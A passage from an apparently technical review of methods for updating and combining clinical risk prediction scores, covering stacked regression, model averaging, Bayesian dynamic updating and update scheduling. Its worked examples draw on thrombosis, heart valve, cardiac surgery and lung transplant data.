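| Hamilton | 0.67 | 7 | −360 | 769 | 0 | 0 |
| Wells | 0.76 | 10 | −307 | 683 | 0 | 0 |
| Modified Wells | 0.77 | 11 | −304 | 684 | 0 | 0 |
| Gagne | 0.81 | 2 | −318 | 650 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Oudega | 0.82 | 2 | −312 | 638 | 0.998 | 0.54 |

Model averaging gives almost all the weight to the Oudega score, even though the Oudega and Gagne scores perform almost equally well. Their AUCs differ by 0.01 and their log-likelihoods by 6, or 0.006 per patient. Because the two scores have the same penalty, the ratio of their weights depends only on the difference in log-likelihood, and it equals e^6, or about 400 to 1. With twice as many patients and the same average difference, the ratio would be e^12, or about 160,000 to 1, so more data makes the imbalance worse.

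This happens because the formula assumes that one of the candidate scores is the true model. Each score's weight is the probability that it is the true one, and with enough data that probability approaches 1 for whichever score fits best, even if all of them are wrong. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes the method as "soft model selection". Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call it flawed when none of the candidates is true, as is normally the case for clinical scores. They recommend choosing weights by how well the combination predicts.

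### Stacked regression

Stacked regression skips the separate updates and fits one logistic regression to the new patients, with the scores' linear predictors (LP) as inputs:

logit(p) = π₀ + π₁ × LP₁ + π₂ × LP₂ + … + π_M × LP_M

The weights cannot be negative. With a single score, the method is logistic recalibration. Combining five scores means estimating six numbers, an intercept and five weights, however many predictors the scores contain.

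In the thrombosis data, stacking gave the Gagne score almost as much weight as the Oudega score. The Gagne score includes previous thrombosis and whether another diagnosis is likely, which the Oudega score lacks, so it can add information even though it fits slightly worse by itself.

The weights can also be used to combine the original scores' coefficients into a single formula. The coefficient for cancer is 0.42 in the Oudega score and 2.0 in the Gagne score, so in the meta-model it is 0.54 × 0.42 + 0.50 × 2.0, or 1.2. A positive D-dimer has a coefficient of 3.0 in the Oudega score and is absent from the Gagne score, so in the meta-model its coefficient is 0.54 × 3.0, or 1.6. A doctor would use the combined formula, which has ten predictors, without calculating the original scores.

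### Why combining reorders patients

Suppose stacking two scores gives weights of 0.90 and 0.18 and a constant of 0. Patient A has log-odds of −3.0 on both scores. Patient B has −3.1 on the first and −1.5 on the second.

| | First score | Second score | Combined log-odds | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.90 × (−3.0) + 0.18 × (−3.0) = −3.24 | 3.8% |
| Patient B | −3.1 | −1.5 | 0.90 × (−3.1) + 0.18 × (−1.5) = −3.06 | 4.5% |

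The first score ranks A above B, but the meta-model ranks B above A, even though the first score has five times the weight of the second. A's lead of 0.1 on the first score contributes 0.09, and B's lead of 1.5 on the second contributes 0.27. Recalibrating the first score alone could never reverse their order.

One reason to require non-negative weights is that they preserve the order of two patients whenever that order is the same on every score. With a negative weight, a patient with the higher risk on every score could get the lower combined prediction.

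### The thrombosis scores in other patients

The stacked score had an AUC of 0.85 in the patients used to fit it, compared with 0.82 for model averaging. In a later talk, also titled *Meta-analysis of clinical prediction models*, Debray gives results for two other groups.

| | Primary care, 791 patients | Secondary care, 1,756 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score | AUC 0.77, slope 1.13 | AUC 0.84, slope 1.29 |
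| Model averaging | AUC 0.77, slope 1.13 | AUC 0.86, slope 1.29 |
| Stacked regression | AUC 0.74, slope 0.82 | AUC 0.88, slope 1.33 |

The talk concludes that the meta-model outperforms existing scores in both settings, but the results support this only for ranking in secondary care. In primary care, which supplied the data for the weights, stacking ranked patients worse than the best single score, though the difference of 0.03 could be due to chance, with about 130 clots in that group. Stacking also left the slope further from 1 in both groups.

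The coefficients may partly explain this. In Debray's thesis, a similar score refitted in what appear to be the same 791 patients has a coefficient of 4.0 for a positive D-dimer and −0.1 for cancer. Stacking had moved both in the wrong direction, to 1.6 and 1.2. However, the coefficient for D-dimer was also above 1.6 in the secondary-care patients, where stacking did better, so this cannot be the full explanation.

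Debray's thesis also tests the methods on small samples, using data from seven thrombosis studies with 7,116 patients. It builds a score from each study, then treats each study in turn as the new population, drawing 200 patients to update or combine the scores and testing on the rest. In 210 repetitions, model averaging had the highest AUC 77 times, stacking 61 times, updating the best single score 40 times, and a new score 32 times. Model averaging therefore does well in small samples even though its weights collapse onto one score, because picking one good score and recalibrating it works well when data are scarce.

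Both ways of combining scores gave only small improvements, of at most 0.01 over the updated single score and 0.02 to 0.04 over a new score built by stepwise selection. With 500 patients, a new score with shrinkage performed best most often, in 73 of 180 repetitions. The test was also more favorable to combining scores than real use would be, because one team built all the scores from the same list of candidate predictors.

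### Four scores for valve implantation

Transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI) replaces a narrowed heart valve through a catheter, mostly in patients for whom open surgery is risky. *A multiple-model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* (Martin, Mamas and colleagues, 2017) combined four scores that predict death within 30 days of the procedure: a German score, the French FRANCE-2, the Italian OBSERVANT and one from the American College of Cardiology. The new data covered all 6,339 patients treated in England and Wales from 2009 to 2014, of whom 5.14% (about 326) died.

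The scores are too different to pool. The German score divides age into five bands, with a coefficient that reaches 2.35 above age 85, while FRANCE-2 only counts age if it is 90 or more, with a coefficient of 0.42. Only OBSERVANT includes diabetes. Three scores include dialysis, with similar coefficients of 1.06 to 1.18.

Stacking can weight whole scores but can't correct one wrong coefficient inside a score or add a new predictor. Martin and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid:

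logit(p) = β₀ + Σ π_m × LP_m + Σ δ_k × x_k

The first sum is stacked regression. In the second, each δ revises the coefficient of one predictor or introduces a predictor that no existing score contains. The fit maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the absolute sizes of the weights and revisions. Unlike a penalty on squares, this penalty can shrink a weight or revision to exactly zero, which drops that score or revision from the model. Cross-validation sets the size of the penalty. Martin and colleagues tried three versions and favour penalising only the revisions, so that a revision is kept only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh its penalty.

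They used bootstrapping to estimate how each method would perform in new patients from the same registry. They then repeated the analysis with two measures of frailty, which none of the four scores includes.

| | Calibration slope | AUC | AUC with frailty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four original scores | 0.35 to 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.64 | |
| American score, recalibrated | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.66 (with coefficients revised) |
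| Stacked regression | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid, three versions | 0.93 to 1.08 | 0.64 to 0.65 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
| New score, stepwise selection | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| New score with shrinkage | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

All four original scores were badly calibrated. The American one predicted the right total (intercept −0.01), but its predictions were too extreme. Stacking the scores corrected the calibration, and so did recalibrating any one of them. Combining them hardly improved the ranking of patients by risk. The frailty measures added about 0.02 to the AUC, and a recalibrated American score gained as much from them as the hybrid did. Each AUC has a confidence interval of about ±0.03, so the table doesn't show which of the better methods is best. It does suggest that doctors would gain more from recording frailty than from combining scores.

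### When a new local score is better

One registry can't show how the answer depends on the amount of data, so the same group ran simulations in *Clinical prediction in defined populations* (Martin, Mamas and colleagues, 2017). Each run had five existing scores, each built on 5,000 patients, and a local population of 150 to 10,000 patients used to stack those scores or build a new one. About 20% of patients had the outcome. A parameter σ set how much the true coefficients varied between populations. The differences between four real heart surgery scores matched σ values of 0.25 to 0.375.

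With fewer than 500 local patients, the new scores were miscalibrated. Stepwise selection made predictions too extreme, and shrinkage made them slightly too cautious. The stacked scores were well calibrated throughout. With fewer than 1,000 patients and similar populations, stacking also ranked patients better and had the smallest errors in predicted risk. The table shows how often the stacked score had a higher AUC than a new score with shrinkage when the populations had identical coefficients.

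| Local patients | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which stacking had the higher AUC | 98.8% | 96.8% | 82.1% | 49.8% | 5.6% | 1.9% |

When σ was above 0.375, a new score was better with 1,000 or more patients. Martin and colleagues recommend combining existing scores if the local dataset is less than a tenth the size of the data used to develop those scores and the patients are similar. They consider a new score appropriate once the local dataset is at least as large as the original data.

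These thresholds are given in patients, but the number of events probably matters more. In the simulation, 500 patients had about 100 events. At the TAVI death rate, a hospital would need nearly 2,000 patients to reach 100 deaths. When the group raised the event rate to 50%, new scores began to outperform the alternatives at smaller sample sizes.

A second simulation, from the paper that introduced the hybrid, compares the hybrid's AUC with those of the two alternatives. The hybrid's figures are for the version that penalises only the revisions.

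| Local patients | Difference between populations | Stacking | Hybrid | New score with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None (σ = 0) | 0.712 | 0.709 | 0.681 |
| 200 | Large (σ = 0.75) | 0.728 | 0.766 | 0.760 |
| 5,000 | None (σ = 0) | 0.728 | 0.734 | 0.733 |
| 5,000 | Large (σ = 0.75) | 0.743 | 0.804 | 0.803 |

The hybrid is never far behind the best method, which is useful because a hospital can't be sure how different its patients are. Both simulations may somewhat overstate how well combining models works in practice, because they draw every population's coefficients from one common distribution and give all populations the same mix of patients.

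### Correlated scores and unstable weights

Scores for the same outcome share many predictors, so their predictions are correlated, and the regression has little information about how to divide the weight between them. In an earlier analysis of the same 1,028 thrombosis patients, Debray, Koffijberg and colleagues, in *Aggregating published prediction models with individual participant data*, gave the Oudega score a weight of 0.41, the modified Wells score 0.77 and the Gagne score zero. Their method differed slightly, and they had already re-estimated the modified Wells coefficients on those patients, which gave that score an advantage. Still, two reasonable analyses of one dataset combined the Oudega score with different scores and reached almost the same AUC (0.86 and 0.85).

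Unstable weights make little difference to the predictions for most patients, but they matter for patients on whom the scores disagree. In the example of patients A and B, changing the weights from 0.90 and 0.18 to 0.50 and 0.58 leaves patient A's predicted risk at 3.8%, because both scores agree on A, but raises patient B's from 4.5% to 8.2%. Doctors also have the most reason to want a combined answer for patients like B.

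Principal components regression deals with the correlation between scores by replacing their linear predictors with uncorrelated mixtures of them. For two similar scores, the first mixture is roughly their average and the second roughly their difference. An analyst can then drop the difference if its weight is too uncertain. Keeping every mixture gives the same predictions as stacking without the non-negative constraint. In the 2017 simulation, principal components regression performed almost exactly like stacking. The constraint also made little difference in the hybrid paper, where Martin and colleagues ran stacking with and without it. They suggest that the hybrid's penalty could handle many correlated scores, but they haven't tested this.

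According to *Combining Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Models*, combining models helps most when their predictions are dissimilar. The four TAVI scores share many risk factors, which may be why stacking them added so little.

### Poor source scores

A meta-model inherits errors from the scores it combines. If small studies or selective publication have inflated all of a score's coefficients, a weight below 1 shrinks them, as in logistic recalibration, but it does not correct an error in a single coefficient. Debray's thesis simulates this with five scores, each built on only 20 events. When the scores differed from the new population only in baseline risk, stacking on 15 local events gave an AUC of 0.87, against 0.86 for updating one score and 0.82 to 0.83 for a newly built score. When the old scores also contained misleading predictors, combining them helped only up to about 30 local events,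 and with more data a new score was clearly better.

The hybrid can revise a bad coefficient, but only if there are enough local events to detect it. Martin and colleagues also warn about hospitals building meta-models out of other meta-models, which makes the quality of the original scores harder to check. If the local records lack one of a score's predictors, nobody can calculate its linear predictor properly. Doctors often treat a missing risk factor as absent, and how this affects the weights is unknown.

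*Robust Updating of a Risk Prediction Model by Integrating External Ranking Information* (2026) reports a less favourable result for stacking. In its 11 simulated settings, including one where the external model matched the new population exactly, the mean squared error of stacking was 24 to 40% higher than that of ordinary least squares on the new data alone. The simulations use least squares instead of logistic regression, so they don't overturn the results for clinical scores.

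### Recent uses

Two recent clinical studies use stacking in a different sense, training the component models on the same patients as the combination. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for predicting venous thromboembolism* (2025) stacks seven algorithms trained on patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. *Baseline CT radiomics for early prediction of post-traumatic hydrocephalus* (2026) stacks a clinical model and a brain-scan model to predict a complication of head injury. When the patients are shared, a component that overfits looks more accurate than it is and gets too much weight, so both studies estimate the weights from predictions for patients left out of each round of training. Published scores don't need this precaution if the new patients weren't used to build them.

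*Upgrading survival models with CARE* (2025) more directly addresses the problem of old scores and new data. Its method fits a flexible new model to the time until an event and combines it with existing models, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. Cross-validation chooses both the weights and the smoothness of the new model. Martin, Jenkins and Sperrin (2025) provide free software, *predRupdate*, for logistic and survival scores. It needs only the published coefficients and a new dataset.

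All these methods estimate the weights once. Martin and colleagues suggest applying the hybrid repeatedly, with each version as an input to the next, so that it adapts as patients and treatments change. They do not test this idea, but dynamic model averaging already recalculates the weights of competing models as new outcomes arrive.

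## Cardiac surgery registries: continuous Bayesian updating

The heart surgery registry for England and Wales recorded about 2,600 operations a month between 2001 and 2011. Dynamic logistic regression can use both the newer data that a one-off recalibration ignores and the older data that yearly refitting discards. Whenever new outcomes arrive, it adjusts each coefficient by an amount that depends on how uncertain that coefficient was and how far the outcomes differed from the predictions.

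McCormick, Raftery and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Logistic Regression and Dynamic Model Averaging for Binary Classification*, set out the version of Bayesian updating that later heart surgery studies adopted. They used it to study what predicted keyhole surgery among 72,189 American children who had their appendix removed between 1996 and 2002. The share who had keyhole surgery rose from 6% to 24% over that period. An ordinary regression on the same data had found no significant difference between Hispanic and white children, because its single coefficient averaged over the whole period. In the dynamic version, the odds ratio for Hispanic children stayed near 1 until 2001 and reached nearly 1.5 by the end of 2002.

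### The monthly cycle

The method needs two things to start: the old score's coefficients, including the constant, and a covariance matrix V, which records how uncertain each coefficient is and how the errors in different coefficients go together. Developers often don't publish V. Su and colleagues suggest estimating it from a tenth of the new data. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. Keep last month's coefficients as the best guess, but widen the uncertainty, because the true coefficients may have moved since.
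2. Predict the risk of each new patient.
3. When the outcomes arrive, combine them with the widened guess.
4. Use the result as the starting point for the next month.

Write θ for the true coefficients and m for their current estimates. The first step is the prediction equation:

θ this month ~ Normal(m, R), with R = V / λ

The forgetting factor λ is a number slightly below 1. Dividing by 0.99 makes every variance about 1% larger. The third step is the updating equation:

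plausibility of θ after the month ∝ probability of the month's outcomes given θ × plausibility of θ before the month

This is Bayes' theorem. Statisticians call the last term the prior and the result the posterior. A logistic model has no exact formula for the posterior, so McCormick and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution, which takes one step of calculation:

new V = (R⁻¹ + sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ)⁻¹

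new m = m + new V × sum of (y − p)x

Both sums run over the month's patients, and x lists a patient's risk factors. As before, p is the predicted risk and y the outcome, so y − p is the prediction error. If patients with kidney disease die more often than predicted, their errors raise the kidney disease coefficient, and raise it more when V shows that the coefficient is uncertain.

Statisticians could widen the uncertainty by adding a separate matrix of expected changes, but a score with 18 coefficients and a constant would then need 190 variances and covariances that nobody knows. The forgetting factor replaces them with one number. The registry also has to keep only m and V, so it could delete the patients' records after each update.

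### One constant worked by hand

Suppose a hospital updates only the constant. Its current correction is 0, with a variance of 0.04 after widening. In the next month, the score predicts 12 deaths and 6 patients die.

Taken alone, the month suggests a correction of log(6/12), or −0.69. With six deaths, the variance of that estimate is roughly 1/6. Weighting by 1 divided by the variance, as in pooling coefficients, gives the old correction a weight of 25 and the new month a weight of 6:

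new correction = (25 × 0 + 6 × (−0.69)) / (25 + 6) = −0.13

new variance = 1 / (25 + 6) = 0.032

With this correction, the score would have predicted about 10.5 deaths. An intercept update using only that month's data would have applied the full −0.69, based on six deaths.

McCormick and colleagues' formula gives a slightly larger correction, −6/(25 + 12) = −0.16, because it weights the month by expected rather than observed deaths. Maximising the posterior exactly gives −0.17. The approximations differ this much only because deaths are so few.

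With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the correction would reach −0.23 after the second month, −0.29 after the third and −0.52 after a year if six patients died in each following month while the original score kept predicting 12 deaths. The correction therefore responds gradually to a lasting change, and a single unusual month has little effect on it.

### How long the model remembers

Dividing a variance by λ multiplies the weight of the old evidence by λ, so after n updates the starting data keep a weight of λⁿ. Su and colleagues updated EuroSCORE in 38 monthly steps. After those updates, 100 deaths in the starting data count as 68 if λ is 0.99 (0.99³⁸ = 0.68) and as 14 if λ is 0.95.

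| Forgetting factor | Weight after 12 months | Weight after 38 months | Long-run memory, 1/(1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100 months |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 20 months |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 10 months |
| 0.50 | 0.0002 | Almost 0 | 2 months |

The last column shows how many months of data the model effectively relies on after running for a long time. Relying on more months makes the coefficients steadier but slower to respond to change. If mortality suddenly fell and stayed low, a long-running model with a factor of 0.99 would take 69 months to make half the necessary correction to its constant, compared with 14 months for a factor of 0.95.

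Su and colleagues tried factors between 0.5 and 1 for both versions of EuroSCORE. Ranking and calibration were best near 0.99, and smaller factors did worse because the estimates then relied on too few recent patients. But mortality hardly changed in their data, from 2.67% in the updating period to 2.69% in the test period. Giving older patients more weight helps when little is changing, so the result doesn't show that 0.99 would also be best after an abrupt improvement in care.

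In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, performance barely changed as the factor varied between 0.50 and 0.99. This is probably because the model estimated its baseline risk almost afresh each quarter, and the factor applied only to the risk factors' effects, which did not change in most scenarios.

A forgetting factor also means little without the length of the update step. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, in *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, updated a heart surgery model after every patient at a Manchester hospital, with a factor of 0.9997. The hospital had about 86 operations a month, so the equivalent monthly factor was 0.9997⁸⁶, or about 0.97, which is faster forgetting than a monthly factor of 0.99.

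McCormick and colleagues use the data to choose the forgetting factor. At each update, their method compares no forgetting (λ = 1) with a fixed value such as 0.99 and keeps whichever made the new outcomes more probable. It can do this separately for each risk factor, so the effect of age can stay fixed while the effect of a new surgical technique changes. In a simulation with a sudden jump in one coefficient, the method's uncertainty widened at the jump and narrowed afterwards.

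### Ten years of British heart surgery

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, applied the method to the same ten years of operations in England and Wales in which the logistic EuroSCORE became outdated. They used that score's risk factors and compared four approaches:

- a model fitted once and never updated
- a model refitted periodically
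- a model fitted to a rolling window of recent data
- dynamic logistic regression

According to the group's conference talk, *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery* (2013), all the models started from the 2001–02 data, the rolling window covered two years, and the dynamic model was updated monthly.

The approaches give different weights to an operation from 18 months ago. A rolling two-year window counts it fully, then drops it six months later. A refit on the latest year alone excludes it. A dynamic model with a factor of 0.99 gives it a weight of 0.83, and that weight declines smoothly over time.

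The constant fell steadily over the decade, in line with falling mortality. The risk factors behaved differently from one another:

| Risk factor | Association with death in hospital, 2001–2011 |
|---|---|
| Urgency of the operation | Relatively stable |
| Hole in the heart wall after a heart attack | Relatively stable |
| Disease of arteries outside the heart | Relatively stable |
| Chronic lung disease | Relatively stable |
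| Weak left ventricle (the heart's main pump) | Lower risk than in the unchanged model |
| Surgery on the aorta in the chest | Lower risk than in the unchanged model |
| Female sex | Higher risk than in the unchanged model |

The rows for arterial disease, lung disease and sex come from Hickey and colleagues' abstract for the talk. Changing the constant alone would have corrected most of EuroSCORE's overestimation, but it would have left the predictions for patients with a weak left ventricle too high relative to other patients'.

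The study tracked coefficients and did not test predictions on later patients, so it shows that the effects of some risk factors changed but not how much more accurate the dynamic model was. A coefficient can also drift for more than one reason. Surgeons may have learned to protect weak hearts better, or hospitals may have started recording milder cases as weak.

### Dutch surgery and the problem of small groups

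Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Prediction by Dynamic Modeling*, did test predictions. They had 95,240 Dutch heart operations from 2007 to 2012 and updated the logistic EuroSCORE in six ways:

- an intercept update
- logistic recalibration
- refitting
- refitting with shrinkage
- a test procedure that chose among these
- Bayesian updating

Each method used one or three years of data, for all heart surgery or for one type of operation, and the researchers tested the result on the following year's patients.

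All six methods brought the average prediction closer to the observed mortality than the original EuroSCORE did. The calibration slope and the AUC were similar across methods, and the choice of method made little difference to comparisons of hospitals' overall results.

The choice mattered in small groups, such as patients having aortic valve replacement, alone or with bypass surgery. For these patients, extensive updating on one year of data gave worse predictions than the original EuroSCORE, even though it was more than a decade out of date. Siregar and colleagues recommend using several years of data or a Bayesian approach for such groups.

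The likely reason is the number of deaths. The registry recorded about 16,000 operations a year. At 2.8% mortality, the rate in later Dutch data, that is about 440 deaths, or more than 20 for each EuroSCORE coefficient. A type of operation that made up a tenth of these would have about 44 deaths, fewer than three per coefficient.

Bayesian updating works better because the prior acts like shrinkage. A coefficient with a prior variance of 0.04 has a prior weight of 25. If the new data contain information equivalent to only one death about that risk factor, the coefficient moves about 4% of the way to the value the new data suggest. If they contain information equivalent to 100 deaths, it moves 80% of the way. The amount of shrinkage therefore differs by coefficient, and there is no need to choose a penalty by cross-validation.

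*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models* simulates an extreme case of the same problem, in which doctors introduce a new treatment and few patients with a certain chronic illness both receive it and have an event. In one version, refitting was possible in only 5% of the simulated datasets in the second quarter and 32% in the fourth. Bayesian updating always worked and had the best ranking.

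### Changing the weights of several models

Dynamic model averaging applies the same idea to several models at once. Each model goes through its own monthly cycle, and each also has a weight, the current probability that it is the right one. The combined prediction is the weighted average of the models' predicted risks. The weights are updated in two steps:

flattened weight of model k = wₖ^α / sum of w^α over all models

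new weight of model k ∝ flattened weight × probability that model k gave to the month's outcomes

The factor α reduces the influence of past data on the model weights, as λ does for the coefficients. Suppose two models have weights of 0.90 and 0.10, and α is 0.99. Flattening changes the weights to 0.898 and 0.102. If the month's outcomes were three times as probable under the second model, the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

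Flattening also limits the problem seen when ordinary model averaging of the thrombosis scores gave nearly all the weight to one of two similar models. Suppose one model's log-likelihood is higher by 0.05 every month. Without flattening, the ratio of the two models' weights grows indefinitely. With α at 0.99 it levels off at e⁵, or about 150 to 1, and with α at 0.95 it levels off at e, or about 2.7 to 1.

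McCormick and colleagues fitted all 512 combinations of nine groups of predictors to the appendix data. At first the model with only a constant had the highest probability. Near the end of 1996 a model with medical factors and the hospital's volume of children's operations overtook it, and by 1998 the leading model had demographic and insurance variables instead of medical ones. The dynamic method's average squared prediction error (Brier score) was about 0.14, the same as for the best fixed model. This is a fairly good result because the dynamic method used only past data, while the fixed model was fitted to all seven years at once and included an indicator for each year.

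There is little evidence on dynamic model averaging in heart surgery. Su and colleagues did not try it because the two EuroSCOREs are too alike to complement each other. Dong and colleagues (2023) used it to combine Bayesian-updated models in *Cardiac surgery risk prediction using ensemble machine learning to incorporate legacy risk*, but found that ensembles of machine-learning models performed significantly better.

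### When patients change places

Each update to a registry's coefficients can change the order in which patients are ranked by risk, while updating only the constant never changes the order of patients scored in the same month. In the invented score from the first section, where an emergency adds 1.3, a 70-year-old emergency patient with healthy kidneys has a linear predictor of 1.9. A 75-year-old with kidney disease who is having a planned operation has 1.7. If monthly updates gradually lower the emergency coefficient, the two patients swap places when it falls below 1.1.

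In the data of Su and colleagues, the AUC of the logistic EuroSCORE rose from 0.819 to 0.829 after dynamic updating. They tested one frozen version of the updated score on later patients, so the gain must come from ranking patients differently. In dynamic model averaging, a change in the models' weights can alter this ranking even if every model's coefficients stay fixed.

Patients scored in different months can change places even when only the constant moves, just as patients from two hospitals with different corrections can.

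### Validating a score that keeps changing

Hospitals normally want to see a score tested before they use it, but by the time a validation study of a dynamic model appears, the model has been updated and the results describe a version that nobody uses. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, consider this the most pressing problem with such models. They found no dynamic prediction model in clinical practice at the time.

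One reply is to validate the updating procedure instead of a single version of the score. In prequential testing, the model predicts each patient's risk before being updated with that patient's outcome. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues did this at the Manchester hospital with 10,770 operations from 2009 to 2019. They built the models on the first three years and tested them on the remaining seven and a half.

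The continuously updated model had an AUC of 0.778 over the whole test period (95% confidence interval 0.747 to 0.809). Its yearly AUC rose from 0.72 in 2012 to 0.84 in 2018, while the other models stayed between 0.67 and 0.75 in 2017 and 2018. It was hardly better calibrated than a model recalibrated once a year. The worst model assumed that the constant would continue the linear trend of the first three years, and it ended up predicting roughly twice the observed odds of death.

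The gain in ranking is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital with about 43 deaths a year in the test period, so the yearly figures are imprecise. The first model was built on only 92 deaths, so some of the improvement may come from replacing poorly estimated coefficients, which would have helped even if surgery had not changed.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) give a second, mathematical reply in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*. They prove a limit on how much worse than the original score a Bayesian updating procedure can do on average, whatever happens to the patients. They measure performance by average log loss, where the log loss for each patient is the negative logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome. Users can set the prior so that the average loss exceeds the original score's by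 no more than, say, 5%.

For Bayesian updating without forgetting, the limit shrinks with the number of patients T and grows with the number of re-estimated values d, in proportion to

(d/T) × log(1 + T/d)

With 500 patients, this is 0.022 for a constant and a slope and 0.126 for 19 coefficients, so the guarantee is much stronger for recalibration than for refitting a whole score. If the coefficients can change over time, as they can with forgetting, the guarantee has an extra term that does not shrink to zero as patients accumulate.

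Feng and colleagues also tested both versions on a machine-learning model that predicted a diagnosis of COPD, using 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco. Recalibrating after every ten patients cut the calibration error (zero is ideal) from 1.53 to 0.69 with the simpler version, which does not allow for change over time, and to 0.45 with the version that does. They consider the simpler version sufficient in most settings, though in this test its error was reduced by about a third when change was allowed for.

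The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period. In simulations, when one of the combined models suddenly deteriorated, predictions got worse for a while before the weights adjusted. The guarantee also does not cover particular groups of patients unless each group has its own updating procedure.

### Shifting advice and the supply of data

Another objection is that a patient could get different advice in March and April. How much a score moves depends on how long it has been running. In the worked example, a month with half the expected deaths shifted the constant by −0.13, which lowers a 10% risk to 8.9%. The same month has much less effect once the model has accumulated more evidence. If 12 deaths a month are expected and the factor is 0.99, the old evidence eventually has a weight of about 1,200, so the shift is −6/1,200, or −0.005, and a 10% risk becomes 9.95%.

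Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues point out that when a score such as QRISK has its annual update, patients' calculated risks jump although their actual risks do not. Monthly updating makes each change smaller, but a patient just above a treatment threshold can still fall below it.

People may also want someone to check the changes. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* is the protocol of a study that updates an existing score. Patient and public representatives asked for initial human oversight, so the researchers planned to update the score every three months for a probationary year, with quarterly meetings, before updating it after every patient.

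Frequent updates can also follow a temporary change too closely. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models* updated a British model for COVID-19 deaths every three months. After its baseline was recalibrated on data from August to October 2020, the model predicted less than a twentieth of the deaths in the following winter wave. The refitted and Bayesian-updated models did well that winter, probably because they included regional infection rates, which recalibration could not add. In the next quarter they predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred, and the original model, which had never been updated, was closest.

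Continuous updating also needs a steady supply of data, with outcomes recorded promptly and in the same way at every hospital. Hickey and colleagues accept that this would take a concerted effort. Jenkins and colleagues conclude from the Manchester data that periodic recalibration is probably enough where the infrastructure is missing. The outcome being predicted also limits how quickly a score can be updated. Deaths in hospital are known within weeks, so monthly updates are realistic. Updates to a score for death within 120 days of surgery would always be at least four months behind, and a ten-year score like SCORE2 would have no complete set of outcomes for the first decade.

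## Kidney injury and lung transplantation: when to update

Hospitals that can't update a score continuously have to decide when to update it. They can follow a fixed schedule, such as a new constant every quarter or a refitted score every January, or they can monitor calibration and update only when it worsens. Monitoring avoids needless changes, but it has to detect drift early enough for an update to help. Researchers have compared schedules using data on American lung transplants, and have tested monitoring against yearly retraining with a kidney injury score for veterans.

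### Five strategies for lung transplants

From 2005 until 2023, the US national transplant network used the Lung Allocation Score to help decide who received a donor lung. The score included a patient's predicted chance of surviving the first year after transplant, and the network updated it only twice in the first decade. Its replacement, the Composite Allocation Score, uses predicted five-year survival instead. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, worked out what more frequent updates would have achieved between 2010 and 2015.

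Schnellinger and colleagues fitted a logistic regression model to 2,853 patients who had a transplant between 2007 and 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. Among the 10,948 patients of the next six years, 13.2% died. They divided these later patients into 24 quarters by transplant date. They tested the model on the first quarter, updated it on that quarter, tested the new version on the second quarter, and so on. Each update started from the previous version.

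One of the five strategies never updated the model. Three others each used one type of update every time, either re-estimating the intercept, logistic recalibration or refitting. The fifth used the closed testing procedure, which keeps the simplest version that does not fit significantly worse than a refitted one. Refitting re-estimated 15 values, and an average quarter had only 60 deaths, or four per value.

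| Strategy, updating every quarter | Brier score | AUC | Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic | Intercept | Slope | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.118 | 0.603 | 291 | −0.75 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Intercept update | 0.113 | 0.605 | 29 | −0.47 | 0.76 | 24 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.113 | 0.601 | 19 | −0.45 | 0.77 | 24 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 118 | −1.66 | 0.12 | 12 |
| Refitting | 0.118 | 0.570 | 358 | −1.84 | 0.02 | 24 |

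The two recalibration strategies had the best (lowest) Brier scores and Hosmer–Lemeshow statistics, and refitting the model every quarter was no better than leaving it unchanged.

The intercepts in this table are hard to interpret by themselves because Schnellinger and colleagues estimated each one together with its slope. After intercept updates, a patient with a predicted risk of 13.2% had an actual risk of about 13.0%, so the average was nearly right despite an intercept of −0.47. With the model that was never updated, a predicted risk of 17.8% corresponded to an actual risk of about 12.3%. The refitted model barely separated low-risk from high-risk patients. Those with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 13%, and those with a predicted risk of 50% had about 14%. Some coefficients could not be estimated from a single quarter. In seven of the 24 quarters, for example, no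 patient had the large rise in creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys) that the model counts as a risk factor.

None of the strategies made this a good model. Giving every patient the same 13.2% risk would have produced a Brier score of 0.115. The unchanged model did worse than that, and the recalibrated ones did only slightly better. The AUC was about 0.60 from the start. It differs slightly between the unchanged and recalibrated models because it was calculated on pooled quarters that had different corrections.

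### Interval and window

Schnellinger and colleagues then varied the update interval from one quarter to eight. Each update used all the data since the last one, so a longer interval also meant more data per update. Separately, they kept quarterly updates but lengthened the sliding window, the stretch of recent data used in each update, from one quarter to as many as eight. The table shows the calibration slopes.

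| | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Longer interval** | | | | |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
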